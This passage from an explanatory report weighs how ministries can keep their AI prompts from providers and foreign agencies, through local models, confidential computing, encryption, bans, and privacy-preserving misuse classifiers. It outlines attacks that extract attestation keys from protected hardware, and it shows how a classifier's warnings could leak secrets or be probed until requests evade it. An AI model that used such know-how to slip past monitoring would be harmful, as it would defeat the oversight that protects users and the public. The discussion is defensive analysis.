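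A project with its own data centres and no American contractor would deprive American agencies of their easiest legal route to the prompts, but it would give the host country's intelligence service a new one. EU data protection law would offer limited help, because it does not govern what member states do for their own national security. If the data centres were in France, a German ministry would have to trust French law and intelligence agencies instead of American ones.

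## How users can keep their queries from the provider

If a ministry runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it sends the AI provider nothing, so a court order to the provider or a dishonest employee there can't expose the ministry's drafts. All other protections rely at least partly on an outsider's hardware, software or promises, but they may let the ministry use a better model.

### Running a model on one's own machines

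The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its index of general capability, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives larger gaps for some skills, including six to seven months in computer security and about seven in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in computer security, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

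These figures may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. Nobody has trained a model on the ministry's own problems, so the larger gap is probably the better guide. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for.

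Suppose the fisheries ministry has 500 officials and chooses Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of an NVIDIA B200 chip as 183 gigabytes. A server with eight of these chips has 1,464 gigabytes, which leaves hardly any room for the conversations, so the ministry needs two servers. The prices below are assumptions.

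| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Two at $500,000 each, replaced after four years | $250,000 |
| Electricity and cooling | 36 kilowatts at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $47,000 |
| Staff | Three engineers at $150,000 each | $450,000 |
| Total | | $747,000 |

This comes to about $125 per official per month, nearly eight times what the median firm in Ramp's records spends per employee but far less than the heaviest users spend. Two servers should easily handle 5,000 short requests a day, but agents that read whole files might need many more servers. Several ministries could share the machines and engineers to save money, although whoever ran the shared system could read all their prompts. A smaller model such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, would fit on two chips but be less capable.

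The ministry must also guard its own logs, probably with fewer security specialists than OpenAI employs. An agent that searches the web still sends its search terms to a search engine. Keeping prompts in-house also doesn't fix faults in the model itself. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write insecure code when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet.

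The ministry also depends on companies continuing to offer their best models as free downloads. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a programming interface, although Alibaba has released other Qwen models for download. If one company's AGI became far more capable than the open-weight models, the ministry would give up much more capability than it does now by running models on its own computers.

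### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a ministry run a model on somebody else's computer, in a hardware-protected area that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It works in three steps:

1. **Protected memory.** The processor encrypts part of its memory with keys that the operating system and the cloud company's software never hold. Recent NVIDIA chips extend the protected area to the processors that run the model, and encrypt the links between them.
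2. **Remote attestation.** When the protected area starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The ministry's laptop checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program the ministry trusts.
3. **Key release.** If both checks succeed, the laptop encrypts the draft so that only the protected area can decrypt it. The model's developer can insist on the same checks before releasing the key to the model's parameters, an arrangement that Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes.

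The model then processes the draft inside the protected area and returns an encrypted answer. Cloud staff, other customers and an intruder who controls the operating system should see only scrambled data. They can still see the timing and length of the ministry's requests.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless. A program that copies every prompt to a log will pass the check if the ministry has approved its fingerprint, so somebody has to inspect the program before the ministry approves it.

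Apple has published one of the most detailed designs for keeping queries private. In 2024, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* set out five requirements for the servers that handle requests an iPhone cannot process itself. The servers must use a person's data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards. Technical limits, not just company rules, must enforce this. Administrators must have no special access while the system is running, and an attacker must not be able to single out one user. Outside researchers must be able to verify that Apple runs the software it has published.

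The requirement against singling out users would obstruct an agency that starts from one person's account, as PRISM analysts do. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address from Apple. An agency that had broken into one server could not easily steer a particular minister's requests to that server.

In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple devices still accept only software Apple has approved, even though Google owns the machines. Apple lists all the Google hardware in the system in a ledger that it can add to but not quietly delete from. For components that could leak data, it requires attestation based on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest supplier should not be enough to cause a leak. Apple was still phasing in some of these protections that summer.

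A government could order Apple to approve software that copies prompts, but the order would be hard to keep secret for long, because iPhones reject any version whose fingerprint is missing from a public log and Apple publishes the programs for inspection. Apple's 2024 terms gave it up to 90 days to publish each program.

Google's *Private AI Compute* promises that sensitive data remains accessible to no one but the user, "not even Google". The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days examining the system, but its review excluded the part built on AMD's protected processors. Particle News' *Google launches Private AI Compute to bring Gemini power to the cloud* reports that the review found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses, and that Google was working on the problem. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes a comparable system for AI features in WhatsApp.

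All three companies built these systems mainly for features on people's phones. A ministry could instead rent a confidential machine from Google Cloud and install an open-weight model on it. To use Claude or GPT this way, it would need the developer's cooperation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have published a design that protects both the customer's data and the model's parameters. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will build such systems, but their standard services still process prompts in readable form.

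### What the protection costs, and how it breaks

Measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, tested NVIDIA's H100 chip at ETH Zurich. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested the same chip for Anonym, a company owned by Mozilla. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, tested the newer B200.

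| Test | Chip | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4 to 8 percent |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15 to 17 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid, well configured | B200 | 1 to 3 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid, badly configured | B200 | 30 to 40 percent |

Wang and colleagues themselves report 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide the difference by the slower speed. Users also waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first word of an answer.

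Configuration explains much of the spread in Asad and Grunseid's results. Each instruction that the main processor sends to the B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a simplified test with about 181 instructions per step, this made the model 2.41 times slower. When they bundled the instructions into one package, it was 1.04 times slower. A vendor has reason to emphasise its best result, but the comparison used the same machine with the protection on and off. For the ministry, even a 17 percent slowdown would be a small drawback.

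The security of the protected area is a bigger worry. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access inserts a device between a computer's memory and its motherboard. Both work because the processor encrypts the same data at the same address the same way each time. TEE.fail's developers extracted the keys that sign attestations, which let them pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, including to NVIDIA's checks. According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks.

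Sakurai argues in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that a real fix requires new hardware, which users cannot realistically wait for. Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each of its processors, so users can tell which organisation manages the machine. Checking the certificate adds about five milliseconds and would stop a criminal from passing off a tampered machine as one in Google's data centre.

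Sakurai's approach would not help a ministry that distrusts the certified organisation itself, because it assumes that the organisation guards its machines properly. The ministry may fear that a government will order the cloud company to let technicians in. Sending in technicians would be slower and riskier than copying a log, and they would have to know which machine handled the ministry's prompts. Confidential computing therefore makes bulk collection much harder, but it may not stop a state that has power over the data centre and is determined to spy on one target.

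The protection has another weakness besides physical access. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, points out that the protected area on the main processor controls the AI chip. A flaw in that area therefore exposes data on the AI chip, so the ministry must trust the chip makers too.

### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the hardware, because the server never decrypts the prompt. In a toy version, the ministry encrypts numbers by multiplying them by a secret key, 7. To add 3 and 5, it sends the server 21 and 35. The server adds them without learning the original numbers and returns 56, which the ministry divides by 7 to get 8.

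Anyone could break this toy scheme with a little effort. Real schemes add random noise and allow multiplication as well as addition. The server must replace a language model's other operations with approximations built from sums and products. It can also do only a limited number of multiplications before it has to perform a slow refreshing step called bootstrapping.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported running an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or about 100 words, through a small open-weight model in 366 seconds on one H100. An earlier method took 1,652 seconds on the same chip. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported a time of 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length, and 25.3 seconds on eight H100s.

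*Cachemir* (2026) takes even longer to write the answer, at 1.61 minutes per token with the same small model. At these speeds, reading a 40-page draft of 26,000 tokens on eight chips would take about 86 minutes (26,000 / 128 × 25.3 seconds), and writing a 300-word answer of 400 tokens would take almost 11 hours (400 × 1.61 minutes). These times are for a model with 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many.

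In most systems that run a language model on encrypted queries, the user's computer takes part in choosing each token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system in which the server chooses the tokens itself, so the user can go offline. It takes 544 seconds per token with GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

Encrypted computation is already fast enough for some simple tasks. You et al. ran BERT, an older model suited to sorting text, in under five seconds on eight H100s, so a ministry could use this method to sort confidential letters. It still reveals each text's length and arrival time to the server. Fan et al. also assume that the server follows the agreed procedure, because encryption alone does not guarantee that it ran the right model.

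### Partial measures

Cheaper measures hide part of what the ministry sends, or limit how long the provider has it.

| Measure | What it hides | What the provider can still read |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | The user's account and network address | The whole prompt |
| Replacing names and figures | Details the software recognises | Everything else |
| Splitting work between providers | The other providers' share | Its own share |
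| Isolated government installation | Everything, if the isolation holds | Nothing |
| Storage in a chosen country | Nothing | Everything |
| Zero data retention | Old prompts, from later intruders or courts | Each prompt while the model runs |

A relay collects requests from many users and forwards them under its own name. Own Your Mind describes a basic mode of one such service, Venice, in which the company that runs the model does not know who sent a prompt but can read all of it, and only a policy stops the company from copying the text. The text may also identify its author, as Lermen and colleagues showed with redacted interviews. A relay used only by one ministry would hide little, because the provider could guess the source of every prompt. OpenPCC, a standard published through the Cloud Security Alliance, therefore combines anonymous requests with confidential computing.

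Software can also replace "Norway" with "Country A" before sending a prompt and put the name back in the answer. But a country that claims the northern fishing grounds is easy to recognise, and a model cannot calculate the effect of a 12 percent cut if the software has removed the number. The answers get worse as the ministry removes more. Splitting the work among providers also makes the answers worse, because no model has the whole problem, and American agencies could still reassemble the parts if every provider were American.

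An isolated installation runs a closed model on computers with no connection to the provider. Microsoft set up GPT-4 in such a system for American intelligence agencies in 2024, and Google sells one for its Gemini models. The customer pays for dedicated hardware and waits for technicians to bring updates. The provider must also hand over its model's parameters, and it may refuse if it does not fully trust the customer's government. The isolation fails if maintenance staff carry data out, so the customer should control the building and inspect whatever leaves it.

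Storing data abroad protects least against the provider's home government, because the CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, wherever it is stored. OpenAI charges 10 percent extra to use its regional services with models released since 5 March 2026. These services may still help a customer comply with local law or keep the data away from another country's police.

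Regional storage, zero data retention and promises not to train on prompts depend entirely on trust in the provider. Customers have no technical way to check where the provider stores their prompts or whether it deletes them.

An independent auditor could make these promises more credible by sending prompts that contain unique phrases and later searching the provider's storage for them. If the provider secretly kept a random 1 percent of prompts, there would be a 95 percent chance that it had kept at least one of 300 test prompts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The test would miss this copying if the provider hid the storage it used, or if it copied only the fisheries ministry's prompts.

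Auditing access logs would address that second problem better. If each log entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, an auditor with a recent copy of the log can detect deletions. The auditor could then ask why an employee had opened the ministry's prompts. SWIFT's overseers at the Treasury can also block a search before it finishes. But an access log doesn't record copies made by another route, and an American secrecy order might forbid the auditor from telling the ministry what the log contained.

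### Bans and official alternatives

Many governments have told their staff not to use certain services. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and Australia banned its products from government devices the following week. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's parent, without the users' knowledge or consent. DeepSeek said it had stopped. The finding did not show that the Chinese state had obtained the prompts.

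Some bans also cover American services. India's finance ministry told its staff in January 2025 to avoid ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices. The US House of Representatives barred Microsoft's Copilot from its computers in March 2024, then announced in September 2025 that it would offer staff a version with stronger data protections. JPMorgan restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT in 2023 and gave them an internal portal to outside companies' models in 2024. The House and JPMorgan ended up relying on contracts, so an outside provider could still receive their prompts.

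Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data storage for it in June 2026, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, also declined because it did not want Anthropic to hold its secret questions. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk assessment that the rule would be unpopular. Customers got the policy changed within three months, which suggests that large buyers have influence over a company as long as competitors offer better terms.

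A few governments have built alternatives. France's digital agency has developed Albert, a set of AI tools for civil servants based on open-weight models. Swiss universities released Apertus, an open-weight model, in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Such systems can handle ordinary paperwork without sending it to an outside provider, but officials with harder problems have a reason to use one.

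Surveys suggest that many employees use AI in ways their employers forbid. In a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries, almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to breaking their employer's rules with it. In a 2024 survey of 6,000 office workers for the company Software AG, 46 percent said they would keep using their own AI tools even if their employer banned them. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither is specific to ministries, where the penalties may be heavier.

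Even a ban that some officials break greatly reduces what the provider receives. If 5 percent of the fisheries ministry's 500 officials broke it once a week, the provider would get 25 prompts a week instead of 25,000. But those 25 would probably concern problems that the approved system had failed to solve, so they could be unusually revealing.

### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

Measures that prevent a provider from reading the ministry's prompts also prevent it from reading a hacker's. OpenAI uncovered the Chinese police programme and Anthropic uncovered the 2025 hacking campaign because their investigators could read what users had typed. With effective encryption and no logs, both companies would have had little but metadata.

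One compromise is to run the safety checks inside the protected area. A classifier reads the prompt there and sends out only a short warning, while attestation lets the customer verify which classifier is running. NCC Group's review of Google's system covered such safety modules. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such technology can strengthen both safety and privacy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

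With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the text can stay on the customer's own storage. In a second form, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law". This exception implies someone could decrypt the logs if a court or agency demanded it. However, OpenAI's August announcement described a version in which only the customer would control the keys, which would be a much stronger protection.

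Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic's equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, costs nothing extra, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud company for storage and transfers. Customers can choose separately whether to store the data, manage the encryption keys and have only software review flagged conversations. Without the last option, people may still read those conversations.

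*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written before OpenAI published its technical paper, argues that keeping text from a provider's employees doesn't keep it from the provider's systems, because the provider's software has to read the text wherever the customer stores it. It also criticizes both companies for not publishing an independent audit or their precise criteria for unsafe use, and for not addressing whether a court could demand logs from a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the provider.

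The warnings could also be used for spying. If a system has ten categories of misuse and three levels of severity, each warning can take 30 values, or about 5 bits of information. If the provider's software attached a warning to each of the ministry's 5,000 daily requests, it could send out about 3 kilobytes a day, or roughly 500 words of the ministry's secrets. A strict limit on the number of warnings would prevent most of this leakage. But a government could still have the provider add a category for "fisheries negotiations", and a single warning would then reveal that talks were under way.

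Publishing the classifier would let customers check for such a category, but it would also let hackers test requests against it until some got through. Giving the code only to a few vetted auditors might avoid this, though foreign ministries would have to agree on which auditors to trust.

Mistakes are harder to correct when nobody at the provider can see the text. If the classifier wrongly flagged one request in a thousand, the ministry's requests would trigger five false alarms a day. OpenAI lets customers show it the relevant conversation when they appeal, so an innocent ministry may have to reveal a secret to keep its account. A customer that holds its own logs could also alter them to hide misuse before anyone investigates. Providers can reduce that risk by verifying customers' identities before granting these terms, which is easier with a bank than with an unknown customer who pays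 by credit card.

It is also unclear how much security the public gains from a provider's access to prompts. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and run it without a provider watching. Monitoring a closed model may therefore delay some attackers only until an open-weight model catches up, which in computer security currently takes six or seven months. That delay gives defenders time to repair their software, so the case for monitoring is strongest for the models furthest ahead of the open ones, which are also the models a ministry gives up the most by avoiding.
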